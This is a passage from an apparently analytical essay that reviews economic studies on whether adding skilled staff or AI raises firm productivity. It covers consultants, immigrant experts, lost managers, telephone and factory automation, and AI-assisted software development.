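The studies also counted different recruits. Babina and colleagues included anyone with AI skills, while Baviskar and colleagues included only people trained by the most-cited scientists. Perhaps only the best recruits add more than they cost in extra staff and equipment. A study with both counts in the same equation could test this, and would also show whether elite graduates still matter after accounting for the number of other AI specialists at the firm. Until then, the larger estimate for elite graduates may reflect the quality of the graduates or of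 the firms that can attract them.

### Strategy consultants in Belgium

It is easier to date the arrival of consultants than of recruits, because a firm typically hires consultants for one short project. In *What Does Consulting Do?*, Bijnens, Jäger and Schoefer (2025) used Belgian tax records from 2002 to 2023, which list nearly all sales between businesses. They looked for clients of the country's ten largest strategy consultancies whose spending on them jumped to at least €50,000 and at least three times its recent average.

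The 296 firms in the analysis spent about €600,000 each on consulting in the first year, or 3% of their wage bill, and about 1% the next year. Fewer than 40% still bought any consulting a year later. If a consultant costs more per hour than an average employee, the consultants added less than 3% to the firm's hours of work. Most of these clients were large firms with high labour productivity, and few were struggling small businesses like those in Mexico. Among large firms, though, the least productive also hired consultants more often than those in the middle.

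Bijnens and colleagues compared each group of clients with a weighted average of firms that never used these consultancies. They chose the weights so that the two had followed the same path over the four years before the project. Labour productivity averaged 3.6% higher at the clients over the year of the project and the following four. The published standard error implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.1% to 7.1%. The gain built up gradually, so it was probably smaller than 3.6% within the yardstick's two-year period.

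Most of the gain seems to have come from having fewer workers. Employment fell by about 2.5% and value added rose by about 1%, though either change could be due to chance. Average pay rose by 2.7%, which does not fit the view that consultants help owners take money from workers. But this increase may be at least partly due to a shift towards better-paid staff, rather than pay rises for individual workers.

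The average estimate for total factor productivity (TFP) was zero. With the same equipment and 2.5% fewer workers, each worker has more equipment. In the standard formula, which gives capital a weight of a third, this raises labour productivity by only about 0.8%, so it explains only part of the difference between the labour productivity and TFP results. TFP fell in the year of the project, when the firm was paying the consultants, and the later estimates were positive but imprecise. The two results may therefore not conflict.

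Bijnens and colleagues think the gains also vary between firms. When they split the clients into halves, the smaller, less productive and less profitable firms gained more in revenue and labour productivity, and their TFP estimates were higher too. Weak firms often recover without help, which could produce the same pattern, so the economists also sorted firms by their results four years before the project instead of one. The findings were very similar. This supports the earlier suggestion that a badly run firm in a rich country could gain more than a well-run one. It also fits the 17% gain in the Indian experiment, which is more than twice the top of the interval around the Belgian average.

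These firms chose to hire consultants. A company might do so because a new owner has already decided to restructure, and the restructuring might have raised productivity without them. In a survey for the study, 64% of 70 academic experts agreed that consultants mainly help managers carry out decisions the managers have already made. Comparing the firms with others that had similar earlier accounts does not solve this problem, because the decision may not show up in those accounts. A fairer comparison would be with firms that a consultancy turned away because it already worked for a competitor, but nobody has systematic records of such refusals.

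### Former consultants as managers in Sweden

A consultant who joins a firm's staff stays to carry out the changes. *Rare Wisdom or Hot Air*, by Distel, Schubert and Sofka, followed 99,927 Swedish firms from 2010 to 2015, of which 2,910 hired at least one former consultant as a manager. Of these, 95% did so only once, so the study is mostly about single hires with authority over other people.

In this study, firms whose growth was slowing hired slightly more former consultants relative to other managers, by about 1.4%. After hiring them, firms opened or closed sites more often, which Distel and colleagues counted as reorganisation. These reorganisations were associated with faster growth in labour productivity. Distel and colleagues found no such association for reorganisations that followed the hiring of managers with traditional careers.

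This is evidence that one person could improve a whole firm by changing how it uses its other staff and resources. It also partly offsets the finding that star analysts did worse after changing employers. Consultants are used to learning how unfamiliar companies work, so their performance may suffer less when they move.

However, labour productivity can rise after a closure without anyone working better. Suppose a firm has two sites with 50 workers each, one producing €80,000 of value added per worker and the other €40,000, for an average of €60,000. If the new manager closes the weaker site, the average rises by 33% to €80,000, while total value added falls by a third. Opening a site could lower the average at first. Finding out whether former consultants make better decisions or close more weak sites would require data on productivity within the sites that remain.

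Distel and colleagues tried to correct for firms choosing their managers. They used the share of local consultants who moved from one consultancy to another, which affects how many consultants other employers can hire but should not directly affect a manufacturer's productivity. The correction depends on this assumption, which might be wrong in a booming region, where consultants change jobs often and other firms prosper too.

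### How much of the gap between firms is due to staff

Firms in the same industry differ greatly in productivity, and leading firms tend to employ better people. One can therefore ask how far a weaker firm could catch up if it had a leading firm's workforce. To calculate this, economists replace the number of workers L in the standard formula with Q × L, where Q is the average quality of a worker:

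Y = A × K^α × (Q × L)^(1−α)

Suppose two bakeries have the same ovens and the same number of staff, but one produces twice as much as the other. Economists who count workers without measuring their skill will attribute the whole difference to TFP. If the better bakery's workers each have 30% more skill, and α is a third, skill accounts for a factor of 1.3^(2/3), or 1.19. The remaining gap in TFP is a factor of 2/1.19, or 1.68. With its rival's workers, the weaker bakery could produce 19% more, but it would still need other improvements to catch up.

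Fox and Smeets (2011) estimated how much staff quality contributes to productivity gaps between firms in eight Danish industries in *Does Input Quality Drive Measured Differences in Firm Productivity?* Before adjusting for staff quality, they found that a firm at the 90th percentile of TFP produced 3.27 times as much as one at the 10th percentile from the same capital and labour. Adjusting for characteristics such as schooling and experience reduced the ratio to 2.68. Using the wage bill to measure staff quality instead explained about as much of the gap. Dividing 3.27 by 2.68 gives 1.22, so staff quality accounts for a gain in output of roughly 22%, or about a sixth of the gap in logarithms.

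That just meets the yardstick, but only for a firm near the bottom that acquires a workforce like those of firms near the top. It would have to replace much of its staff and train the replacements within two years, and would still be far behind. The 22% is also only a rough guide, because the firms at a given percentile may differ from one measure to another.

The OECD's *The Human Side of Productivity* (2021) found a larger share across ten countries. The skills and diversity of workers and managers accounted for about a third of the labour productivity gap between the most productive tenth of firms in each industry and those in the middle. If the leading firms are twice as productive as the middling ones, a third of the gap in logarithms corresponds to a 26% gain (2^(1/3) ≈ 1.26). The gain is at least 20% if the leaders are at least 73% more productive. The OECD's share is not directly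 comparable with Fox and Smeets's, since they measured TFP and compared the top with the bottom.

These figures could overstate what better staff would achieve. If well-run firms attract good people, some of the gain attributed to staff comes from good management. Hiring away a rival's employees would also break up the teams and routines that made them productive. The figures could also be too low, because schooling and experience miss much of what makes someone good at a job, and pay reflects only part of it. Managers may also have created practices that are counted as an advantage of the firm rather than of its staff.

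Even a perfect calculation would give an upper limit only on what a firm could gain by copying existing workforces. Low- and medium-skilled employees make up a substantial share of the staff even at the OECD's leading firms, so the data include no firm like one staffed by a thousand copies of its best employee. The OECD did find that the productivity gain from a larger share of highly skilled staff shrinks as that share rises, as Cowen's argument about complements would lead us to expect.

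## When many experts arrive or leave at once

The firms in those records mostly added skilled people a few at a time. Larger and more sudden changes usually have political causes. The collapse of the Soviet Union sent hundreds of thousands of educated people to Israel and hundreds of leading mathematicians to the United States. In the 1930s, the Nazi persecution of Jews drove many highly qualified managers out of German companies. These are natural experiments, in which an outside event rather than the employer's plans changes the supply of staff.

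### Soviet immigrants in Israeli factories

More than a million people moved from the former Soviet Union to Israel between late 1989 and 2001. The 330,000 who came in 1990 and 1991 increased Israel's potential labour force by 8%. About 60% of the early arrivals had some college education, twice the share among Israeli-born Jews, and the country's supply of engineers and doctors roughly doubled in four years. Paserman (2013) used annual surveys of Israeli manufacturers to test whether firms that employed more of these immigrants became more productive.

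Immigrants made up 15% to 17% of the average firm's staff, and many were educated, but few did skilled work in the first few years. Between 1993 and 1997, the share of immigrants in the surveyed firms who were production workers fell from nearly 94% to about 82%, while the share who were scientists rose from 4.3% to 9.8%.

Paserman compared output per worker at firms with different shares of immigrants, after allowing for capital, materials, firm size, research spending and industry. Firms with an immigrant share 10 percentage points higher produced 0.2% more per worker, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.3% to 0.8%. Materials make up roughly half of output, so the percentage gain in value added would be about twice as large, but under 2% even at the top of the interval.

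The same estimate implies that immigrants were about as productive as Israeli-born workers. The central estimate is that they were 7% more productive, with an interval from 10% less to 23% more. When Paserman looked at changes over time, immigrants appeared to be 21% less productive. Among firms that took part in all the surveys, the shortfall was 8%, which could be due to chance.

The results differ between low- and high-technology industries. The table shows the change in output per worker associated with a 10-point rise in the share of immigrants. The intervals come from the published standard errors.

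| Comparison | Low-technology firms | High-technology firms |
|---|---|---|
| Between firms, 1993 and 1997 | −1.0% (−2.0 to −0.1) | −0.4% (−4.6 to 3.9) |
| Changes over time, all firms | −1.3% (−1.9 to −0.6) | −0.3% (−2.6 to 2.0) |
| Changes over time, firms in every survey | −1.7% (−2.6 to −0.9) | 3.2% (0.4 to 6.0) |

Low-technology firms with more immigrants did worse in every comparison. Among high-technology firms, only the last comparison shows a gain. Paserman sees a hint that skilled immigrants and advanced technology are complements. That may be right, but the other two high-technology estimates are close to zero, and all three are imprecise because only 7% to 9% of the firms were in high technology.

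Paserman suggests that workers in unsuitable jobs may have harmed productivity in low-technology firms. The negative association in these firms was particularly strong for immigrant scientists. But these comparisons do not adjust for differences between industries within each technology group, so immigrants may instead have found work in industries that were already struggling. Paserman also analysed whole industries, predicting where new immigrants would work from where earlier ones had worked. This should have reduced the problem and revealed any benefit that spread between firms in an industry, but the results showed no clear effect.

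Israel's other inputs also took time to catch up. Capital per worker in manufacturing fell by about 10% between 1990 and 1992, returned to its old level by 1995 and then grew quickly. In the constant-elasticity formula, this means "everything else" had caught up with the extra labour after about five years. Manufacturing productivity also grew steadily from 1995. Immigration does not seem to explain this growth, because firms that employed more immigrants did not have faster productivity growth, and manufacturing productivity was rising quickly in other countries too.

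### Soviet mathematicians in American universities

The mathematicians who left the Soviet Union went straight into expert work. Borjas and Doran (2012), in *The Collapse of the Soviet Union and the Productivity of American Mathematicians*, identified 336 who settled in the United States. They added only about 1% to the roughly 29,400 mathematicians already active there, but they published an average of 27 papers each between 1992 and 2008, four times as many as the average American mathematician.

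Soviet and American mathematicians had specialised in different fields during decades of isolation, so Borjas and Doran could compare fields that received many émigrés with fields that received few. In fields that the Soviets had favoured, such as integral equations, the émigrés soon published about 12 papers for every 100 by other mathematicians in the United States. In typically American fields, they published fewer than four. If the newcomers' ideas had mainly helped their colleagues, Americans in the Soviet-style fields should have gained most.

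After the Soviet émigrés arrived, an American mathematician whose earlier work had the same mix of fields as Soviet mathematics published about 2.2 fewer papers over 17 years than one whose work was unrelated to it. The American average for the period was 6.8 papers. Mathematicians at universities that hired émigrés were also more likely to leave, especially early in their careers, and those who left tended to go to places that produced much less research.

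Borjas and Doran then estimated what the established Americans would have published if the émigrés had not come. Their two methods give slightly different results for total output.

| Papers per year | Expected without the émigrés | Established Americans | Émigrés | Difference in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1992 to 1999 | 9,482 | 8,875 | 371 | −2.5% (−6.4 to 1.4) |
| 1992 to 2008 | 7,548 | 7,399 | 433 | +3.8% (−0.6 to 8.1) |

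Neither difference is statistically significant. Total citations rose by about 4% in the longer period, which could also be due to chance.

Borjas and Doran attribute the losses largely to the fact that the number of research posts barely changed. Doctorate-granting mathematics departments had 6,008 full-time faculty with doctorates in 1990–91 and 6,147 four years later. In the higher-ranked departments, the number fell from 3,740 to 3,613. A university that hired a Soviet mathematician therefore often had one fewer post for someone else. Some of the displaced Americans moved to jobs with more teaching, and others left for fields such as finance, where they may have done valuable work without publishing it.

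A rough calculation fits this explanation. The average American mathematician published 0.4 papers a year. If each émigré had replaced one such person, the country would have lost about 134 papers a year and gained 433, a net increase of about 300. The estimated increase for the longer period is 284. The estimate has a wide interval, so the close match may be a coincidence, but the calculation shows how a fixed number of posts can turn a large addition of talent into a small increase in output.

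The estimate for the longer period also supports a more optimistic reading. If the émigrés did raise total output by 3.8%, the effect was small mostly because they made up only about 1% of the country's mathematicians. If they had taken a tenth of the posts and remained four times as productive as the people they replaced, total output would have risen by about 30%. That would be a sharp improvement with no additional posts, but a university would have to replace existing staff to achieve it.

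Competition for readers' attention, as well as for jobs, could explain the losses, because Soviet mathematicians who stayed at home could now also publish in Western journals. Borjas and Doran therefore compared 26 countries and found larger losses where more émigrés had settled, and also where mathematicians already published in the same journals as foreigners, so both kinds of competition probably mattered. A benefit that all American mathematicians shared equally would be hard to detect by comparing them with each other. There was some exchange of ideas, since the share of American citations going to Soviet research roughly tripled.

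A company that can create new posts can hire better experts without losing its existing ones. In the 2007 visa lottery, for example, small firms that won visas did not employ fewer American-born graduates. But a company may have other fixed limits, such as the number of products it can test each year. If it hires ten excellent engineers but can test only three designs, the new engineers' designs will partly replace those of the existing engineers, as the émigrés' papers did.

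### When experts leave

Cowen claimed that shrinking harms an organisation more than growing helps it. The best evidence on a sudden loss of many senior people comes from Nazi Germany. In 1932, people of Jewish origin held 15.8% of the senior management posts in firms listed on the Berlin stock exchange. After Hitler took power in January 1933, firms began to dismiss them, and the share of posts they held fell by about a third within the year and almost to zero by 1938.

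*Discrimination, Managers, and Firm Performance* (Huber, Lindenthal and Waldinger, 2021) compared firms that had employed Jewish managers with firms that had not. The average affected firm had lost 22% of its senior managers. Its share price fell by about 10% relative to the unaffected firms and had not recovered by 1943, when the data end. Dividends fell by about 7.5%, and the return on assets fell by 4.1 percentage points. The study did not measure value added per worker, so its results cannot be compared directly with the 20% yardstick.

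Persecution might also have harmed these firms in other ways, such as through boycotts or hostile officials. But Huber and colleagues found a similar effect when they looked only at firms that the Nazi government favoured, and when they controlled for boycotts of shops and for firms that the public regarded as Jewish. Share prices also fell only at firms where the dismissed managers had accounted for a large share of the university graduates or of the links to other companies. General persecution would be unlikely to produce that pattern.

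Share prices did not fall where the dismissed managers had mainly contributed experience. This is surprising because Penrose argued that managers who know the firm are the hardest to replace. The German firms seem to have found education and outside contacts harder to replace than experience, even though a recruit can bring both on the first day.

The persistence of the losses also counts against part of the sceptical argument. If the firms could not make up for the missing managers in ten years, good managers must have been scarce, and a larger supply should have been valuable. However, the dismissals removed qualified people from the whole economy at once, whereas an ordinary firm that loses a fifth of its managers can recruit from a much larger pool. Huber and colleagues note that studies of the deaths of chief executives often find only small changes in share prices, in either direction.

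Deaths also provide evidence on how losing a colleague affects close collaborators. Jaravel, Petkova and Bell (2018), in *Team-Specific Capital and Innovation*, used American tax and patent records to identify 4,714 inventors who died at 60 or younger. They matched each one with a living inventor of the same age and number of patent applications, then compared the two inventors' collaborators. Eight years after the death, the collaborators of the inventors who died were earning 4% less than the others and had 15% fewer patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them.

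The losses came mainly from inventions that the pair could no longer make together. The losses were larger when the two had collaborated closely, and disruption to the employer did not explain them. Jaravel and colleagues conclude that inventors gradually learn how to work with a particular partner.

In *How Substitutable Are Workers?*, Jäger, Heining and Lazarus (2024) studied 34,000 unexpected deaths of workers in Germany. On average, the remaining workers' pay rose and they became more likely to stay. The pay gains went mostly to people in the same occupation as the worker who died. Jäger and colleagues infer that replacing people is expensive, because a death should not affect colleagues' pay if an employer could replace the worker at once and at no cost. In another version of the paper, they report that the effects lasted several years.

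In the 2022 version, Jäger and Heining found that colleagues in *other* occupations lost pay when a highly skilled or specialised worker died. This would be expected if skilled workers complement colleagues in other jobs and substitute for those in the same job. Similarly, in the 2007 visa lottery, the pay of most existing staff at smaller firms rose when a skilled recruit arrived. But pay also depends on bargaining. A chemist may get a rise after a fellow chemist dies because the firm is keen not to lose another, even if it is producing less.

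### Whether losses hurt more than additions help

Cowen's asymmetry follows from almost any model with diminishing returns. In the constant-elasticity formula, with an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, a firm that loses half of its skilled work loses 33% of its output, while a firm that increases its skilled work by half gains 20%. For a 10% change in skilled work, the loss and the gain are nearly equal, at 5.3% and 4.8%. The knowledge-hierarchy example is more extreme, since losing the only expert reduces the team's output far more than hiring a second one raises it.

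Team experience is another reason to expect departures to hurt a firm more than arrivals help it. A departing expert immediately takes away years of experience working with the team, while a new one has to build it from nothing. The people who leave may also be better suited to the firm than the average applicant, because the firm chose to keep them.

None of these studies measures gains and losses in the same firms using the same outcome measure, so they can't show how large the asymmetry is. They show that losses can last a long time, although the German companies lost value but did not collapse. A fair test would follow two similar firms when a team of experts leaves one to join the other. If Cowen is right, the old employer's output should fall more than the new employer's rises.

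### Uber's robotics team

The taxi-hailing company Uber did something close to this in early 2015, when it hired about 40 researchers and engineers from Carnegie Mellon University's National Robotics Engineering Center to develop self-driving cars. Because many of them had worked together, Uber gained part of an existing team. By September 2016, its customers in Pittsburgh could ride in self-driving test cars with a human ready to take over.

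Uber never turned the tests into a driverless taxi business. In March 2018, one of its test cars killed a pedestrian in Arizona, and Uber suspended testing on public roads for months. In December 2020, it agreed to transfer its self-driving unit to a rival, Aurora, and invest $400 million in that company.

Uber's team produced a demonstration in less than two years but no commercial service in nearly six. This fits Kremer's O-ring model, in which one unreliable task can destroy most of the value of the others. The lack of a service does not prove that more talent was useless, because Uber also fought a trade-secrets lawsuit and cut costs during the pandemic, and other companies also took many years to develop driverless taxis.

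### Meta's recruitment of AI researchers

In 2025, Meta made a more expensive attempt to buy expertise. Its Llama 4 models had disappointed many developers in April. In June, it agreed to invest about $14 billion in the data company Scale AI and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI laboratory. Meta then recruited dozens of researchers from OpenAI, Google and other rivals.

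Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, said that Meta had offered some of his staff signing bonuses of $100 million. One researcher who moved to Meta denied receiving one, and Meta executives said that Altman had exaggerated. At least two recruits returned to OpenAI within weeks. In October, Meta cut about 600 jobs from its AI division, so its AI staff did not grow by the full number of recruits.

A few dozen researchers were less than 0.1% of Meta's more than 70,000 employees, so any early effect on Meta's value added per worker would be impossible to distinguish from the effect of changes in the advertising market. The quality of Meta's AI models is a more sensitive measure. Meta released a new model, Muse Spark, in April 2026, about ten months after it began the hiring campaign. That is well within the yardstick's two years, but a new model is not in itself a gain in productivity.

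Comparing Muse Spark's scores on independent tests with those of rival models can show how far Meta caught up, but not how much of the improvement came from the recruits. Meta's capital spending, much of it on data centres, rose from about $39 billion in 2024 to about $72 billion in 2025, so the new researchers had far more computing power than their predecessors. Meta could also learn from methods its rivals had published, and the laboratory's new leaders could set different priorities for existing staff.

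One way to isolate the recruits' contribution would be to train two models of the same size with equal data and computing power, one using the old team's methods and the other using the new team's. If the new methods gave much better results, expertise would explain at least part of the improvement. Even then, the effects of money and talent would be hard to separate completely, because Meta hired researchers and invested in data centres at the same time, and researchers who can choose their employer often choose the one that offers them the most computing power.

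## From a written plan to changed practice

When Patel asked whether bottlenecks would cancel out the benefit of many more brilliant colleagues, Cowen told him to visit a mid-ranking state university and sit with the committee planning how to use AI in the curriculum. Cowen predicted that the committee would produce a report that sounded as if GPT-4, an AI model of the time, had written it. "The report will not be bottlenecked, I promise you." In his example, the university has no shortage of good reports.

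The *implementation gap* is the difference between what a plan says will change and what changes in daily work. Suppose a consultant advises the bakery to rearrange its night shift so that the oven never stands idle, and six months later the shift is the same as before. There are at least five possible causes:

- Information: the owner doubts that the new shift would pay, or the bakers don't know how to run it.
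- Incentives: the bakers earn a fixed sum per loaf and expect to lose money while they learn.
- Authority: the night manager likes the plan but has no power to change anyone's hours.
- Habit: everyone agrees with the plan, but the manager copies out last week's rota because she always has.
- The need to change several things together: the new shift is useless until the miller delivers earlier and the shop opens earlier.

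A brilliant recruit can supply information quickly but may be no better placed than anyone else to deal with the other four. In the Indian experiment, for example, plants that received only a diagnosis adopted about a third as many new practices as plants that also received hands-on help.

### Tested messages that American cities did not keep

Between 2015 and 2019, the Behavioural Insights Team, an organisation that applies psychology to public services, helped 30 American cities run 73 randomised trials of letters, emails and other messages. Some messages asked residents to pay overdue bills, and others encouraged people to apply for police jobs. City staff helped design each message and dealt with legal and political objections before the trial. On average, the new messages raised the share of people who did what the city wanted from about 15% to 17%.

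In *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption*, DellaVigna, Kim and Linos (2024) followed up with every department involved two to six years after the trials. Cities had adopted the tested message in 20 of the 73 cases, or 27%. Success in the trial made little difference. Cities adopted 30% of the messages that produced a statistically significant improvement and 25% of those that produced no improvement.

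The most important factor was whether the city was already sending a similar message before the trial. The numbers of successful trials in this table come from the published percentages.

| | City already sent a message | Message was new |
|---|---|---|
| Trials | 21 | 52 |
| Adopted afterwards | 14 (67%) | 6 (12%) |
| Trials with a statistically significant improvement | 10 | 23 |
| Adopted after such an improvement | 9 | 1 |
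| Average gain if cities had adopted every message that helped | 3.24 points | 2.48 points |
| Average gain from what they adopted | 2.31 points | 0.32 points |

Cities therefore kept nearly all the successful changes to existing messages and dropped nearly all the successful new messages. Across all 73 trials, they obtained about a third of the available gain. The 118 researchers, officials and others who forecast the results expected the adoption rate to be 11 percentage points higher for changes to existing messages than for new ones. The actual difference was 55 points.

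DellaVigna and colleagues attribute the gap to habit, which they call organisational inertia. If a clerk already sends a letter every year, the city only has to change the wording, but a new letter has to become part of somebody's job. When cities failed to adopt a new message, they had stopped sending anything. The gap was about as large for emails as for letters, so postage does not explain it. Differences between well-run and badly run cities do not explain it either, because the same gap appeared between trials within a city. New messages were not chosen at random, so cities may also have cared more about the subjects of their existing letters, but the gap did not shrink after allowing for the policy area, the seniority of the staff and other differences.

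Habits may persist because nobody with authority intervenes. When the economists asked city officials what would help them adopt a successful message, the officials ranked prioritization by decision-makers first, and stronger evidence and reminders last. One official called this work an "extra" on top of people's regular jobs.

These cities had outside experts, a tested solution and evidence from their own residents, so more expertise would probably have added little. But they weren't competing with other cities for residents by writing better letters, and most of the forecasters expected firms to adopt more of what they test than cities do. DellaVigna and colleagues know of no comprehensive records from firms that would show whether this is true.

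### A cutting tool that football makers did not use

The football makers of Sialkot, in Pakistan, export almost everything they make to competitive markets. They cut pentagons and hexagons from sheets of artificial leather with a metal die. Atkin, Chaudhry and colleagues (2017), in *Organizational Barriers to Technology Adoption*, describe a die they invented that fits more pentagons onto each sheet. It reduces a firm's total costs by about 1%. Because the average profit margin was only 8%, that saving would raise profits by about 11% at unchanged prices.

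In May 2012, the economists gave the die to 35 randomly chosen firms and expected them to start using it quickly. Fifteen months later, only five had made more than 1,000 balls with it. The die evidently worked, though, since a large firm that had received nothing bought 40 of them.

Owners who had not adopted the die most often blamed resistance from their employees. More than 90% of firms paid cutters by the piece, and the new die slowed them down, at least while they were learning, so cutters would earn less while the owner kept the savings on leather. Some cutters therefore told their employers that the die was no good. The large firm that bought 40 dies paid its cutters a monthly salary plus a bonus, so working more slowly threatened their pay less.

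Atkin and colleagues then ran a second experiment with the 31 original firms still in business. At 15 of them, they explained the conflict of interest to the owner and offered one cutter and one printer a bonus of about a month's earnings ($150 and $120, respectively) for showing the owner that they could use the die. At the other 16, they reminded the owner of the die's benefits and offered another demonstration. Each group had 13 firms that had not yet adopted the die. Within six months, five of the 13 with the bonus offer adopted it, and none of the 13 in the other group did. If the bonus had no effect, a gap this large would arise by chance about 4% of the time.

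The two bonuses together cost less than the median firm would save in three weeks of using the die. Owners could have paid the bonuses themselves, but either did not think of it or found it too much trouble to change how they paid people. Hiring better cutters would not have solved the problem, because a more skilled cutter on the same piece rate would have had the same reason to resist. An outside engineer who measured the waste might have solved it, because the owners also lacked honest information. The experiment cannot separate the effect of the money from the effect of the explanation and the demonstration in front of the owner.

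### AT&T's telephone operators

A bonus for two people was enough in Sialkot because the die required few other changes, but replacing telephone operators required many. In early telephone networks, an operator connected each call by plugging a wire into a switchboard. Almon Strowger, a Kansas City undertaker, invented a mechanical switch in 1889 and offered it to the Bell System, the network of telephone companies that AT&T came to head. Bell did not reply, according to the Richmond Fed. Its managers valued the flexibility of human operators and disliked making customers dial for themselves.

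Feigenbaum and Gross (2021), in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation*, date AT&T's first dial telephones to November 1919, in Norfolk, Virginia. Dial service covered 32% of the Bell System by 1930 and 60% by 1940. The last manual exchange, on Santa Catalina Island in California, closed in June 1978, almost 90 years after Strowger invented the automatic switch.

Operators also timed calls, wrote the tickets for billing, looked up numbers and helped callers who had trouble getting through. To do without them, AT&T needed new handsets, directories and billing methods, and sometimes new buildings. Callers were used to asking for an exchange by name, so the company put letters on the dial. It used newspapers, radio announcements and short films in cinemas to teach people to dial. Regulators had to approve any change in prices. In cities of up to 100,000 people, the number of operators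 fell by nearly half after the switch to dialing, while the telephone companies took on more clerks, mechanics and electrical engineers.

Feigenbaum and Gross use a simple model to show why a firm might reject a machine that is cheaper than the worker it replaces. One central task, such as connecting calls, is part of every other activity. In simplified form, the unit cost of an activity is

g = 1 − ½α(m₀ + m₁) − β × (1 if m₀ = m₁, otherwise 0)

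where m₀ is 1 if a machine does the central task and 0 if a person does, and m₁ is the same for the activity's own task. α is the saving from automating both tasks, and β is the benefit of using matching methods for the two. Take α = 0.2 and β = 0.15. With people doing everything, the cost is 0.85. If the firm automates only the central task, it saves 0.10 but loses the 0.15 from matching methods, so the cost *rises* to 0.90. If it automates both, the cost falls to 0.65, or 24% below the original, before counting the price of the machines. A firm that tried one change at a time would conclude that the machine was a mistake.

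The 90-year figure overstates how long organisational obstacles alone delayed AT&T. When the company tested automatic equipment in the early 1900s, it found no material saving or improvement in service. The machines did not match operators' speed and accuracy until the late 1910s. After that, the benefit depended on the size of the city, because the number of possible connections grows roughly with the square of the number of subscribers. With 45,000 subscribers, more than a billion connections are possible. By 1940, 98% of the 50 largest cities studied had at least partly converted to dial, compared with 7% of those outside the largest 500. For large cities, then, the change took about 20 years from the first installation, which is still ten times the two years allowed by the yardstick.

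AT&T was also a regulated monopoly, so few customers could leave for a rival with faster service. Feigenbaum and Gross point out that the change took just as long in Britain (1912 to 1976) and Australia (1912 to 1991). But state organisations ran the telephones in both countries, so we can't tell from these cases how competition would have affected the pace.

### Electric motors in factories built for steam

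Electricity, Cowen's own example of slow adoption, required changes to factory buildings as well as to the work. The economic historian Paul David gave the best-known account in *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990). In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the power down to the machines. Machines that needed a lot of power had to stand near the shafts, and factories often had several floors to keep the shafts short. At first, many owners used an electric motor to turn the same shafts, which saved some fuel but changed the work little.

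The larger gains came when each machine had its own motor. Managers could then arrange machines in the order the work was done, stop one without stopping the others, and use lighter, single-storey buildings. These changes usually required a new factory, which engineers and architects first had to learn to design. In 1899, nearly two decades after the first power stations opened, electric motors supplied less than 5% of the mechanical power in American factories, and manufacturing productivity didn't surge until the 1920s.

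David attributed part of the delay to existing factories that still worked well. An owner with a sound steam plant could reasonably keep it until it wore out. Even if an expert in electric motors had joined the firm in 1900 and described a better factory exactly, the owner might still have been right to wait.

### How fast firms can move, and whether competition makes them

Some new methods spread quickly, such as hybrid seed corn, vaccines and antibiotics. Feigenbaum and Gross use these examples, none of which required farmers or doctors to reorganise their work much. They cite a similar distinction for AI, between tools that fit into an existing step, such as detecting fraudulent payments, and tools that need a new system around them. The city trials fit this pattern, since cities readily improved letters they already sent. A firm should therefore gain soonest from new talent, human or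 artificial, where the improvement fits into an existing routine.

Cowen does not think every organisation is like the university committee. He told Patel that change would come "very quickly" in some less regulated parts of the economy. He also argued that many decisions require courage, which is scarce, and that companies need less of it when their founders are still in charge. If Mark Zuckerberg decides to change Meta's direction, it is hard for anyone there to refuse. Such a founder's advantage is authority, so a thousand talented recruits who lacked it would not be a substitute.

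The evidence is mixed on whether competition makes slow firms adopt new technology faster. Fierce competition in export markets did not make the football makers adopt the die within 15 months. Atkin and colleagues cite a classic study of large American steel firms, half of which took more than ten years to adopt new coke ovens or annealing lines that all of them eventually used. Competition can even slow investment. In a study cited by Feigenbaum and Gross, cement plants with more competitors were less likely to install fuel-efficient kilns, apparently because each plant sold too little to recover the cost. A slow firm also loses customers only once a faster rival has the capacity to serve them. Competition may therefore remove many slow firms over a decade or two, but it is unlikely to do so within two years.

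### Selling implementation along with AI

AI developers and consultancies now sell help with putting AI to work. In February 2026, OpenAI introduced Frontier, a service for running AI agents inside companies, and offered to send engineers to work alongside clients' staff. It soon announced partnerships with the consultancies McKinsey, Boston Consulting Group, Accenture and Capgemini. In December 2025, Accenture said it would train about 30,000 of its people to work with Claude, Anthropic's AI model, but that figure does not measure how many of them work in clients' offices.

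These services suggest that many firms need more than access to a model to get full value from it, but they do not show which cause of the implementation gap matters most. Visiting engineers can supply information and connect the AI to a client's records, but they cannot order the client's departments to work differently. Sellers also have commercial reasons to offer such help, because consultancies charge for it and a developer is harder to replace once its engineers have built a client's systems.

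Patel could also cite these services to support his view that current models lack abilities that people have. Tracking how many hours of outside help a typical client needs as models improve could test this. If the hours fall steeply, much of the difficulty lay in the models. If they stay the same, and the engineers spend most of them waiting for approvals and persuading departments to change, Cowen's committee better explains the difficulty.

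## What firms have gained so far from AI that does skilled work

The best evidence on step 3 of the sceptical argument, the claim that firms gain only slowly from AI, comes from software, where programmers leave a record of each stage of their work. They save small batches of work as *commits* and bundle these into a *pull request*, a proposed change that colleagues check before merging it into the product. The team periodically publishes a *release*, a new version for users. If AI speeds up only writing code, the code may wait for a reviewer or end up in a product that few people want.

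### A company that set out to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a software company with several hundred engineers asked them to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer per month. The company put no limits on the use of AI coding tools. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers there from January 2024 to April 2026.

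The company reached its target in the tenth month. Pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Other changes at the company may explain part of the rise, so He and colleagues compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI with other developers' output in the same months. Their main estimate is that AI raised a developer's output to 1.46 times its earlier level by April 2026. About 12% came as soon as the developer started using AI, and the rest built up with use.

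The size of this effect is uncertain because developers chose when to start using AI and how much to use it, and productive developers accumulate AI use faster. Two other methods, which compare AI users only with people who had not yet started, give average gains of about 14% and 18%, but neither is clearly different from zero. Developers don't seem to have met the target by splitting their work into smaller pieces, since the median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the gain.

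Human review did not keep up. The number of pull requests roughly tripled while the number of reviewers grew by half, leaving about twice as many per reviewer. The company turned to automatic review, and the share of pull requests that any colleague reviewed fell from 89% to 68%. The share that received a written comment from a colleague fell from 39% to 21%. Each developer produced about 8.3 pull requests a month that received such a comment in early 2025, and about 9.3 a year later. By that measure output rose by only 12%, but the measure may leave out good work, since a good change may need no comment.

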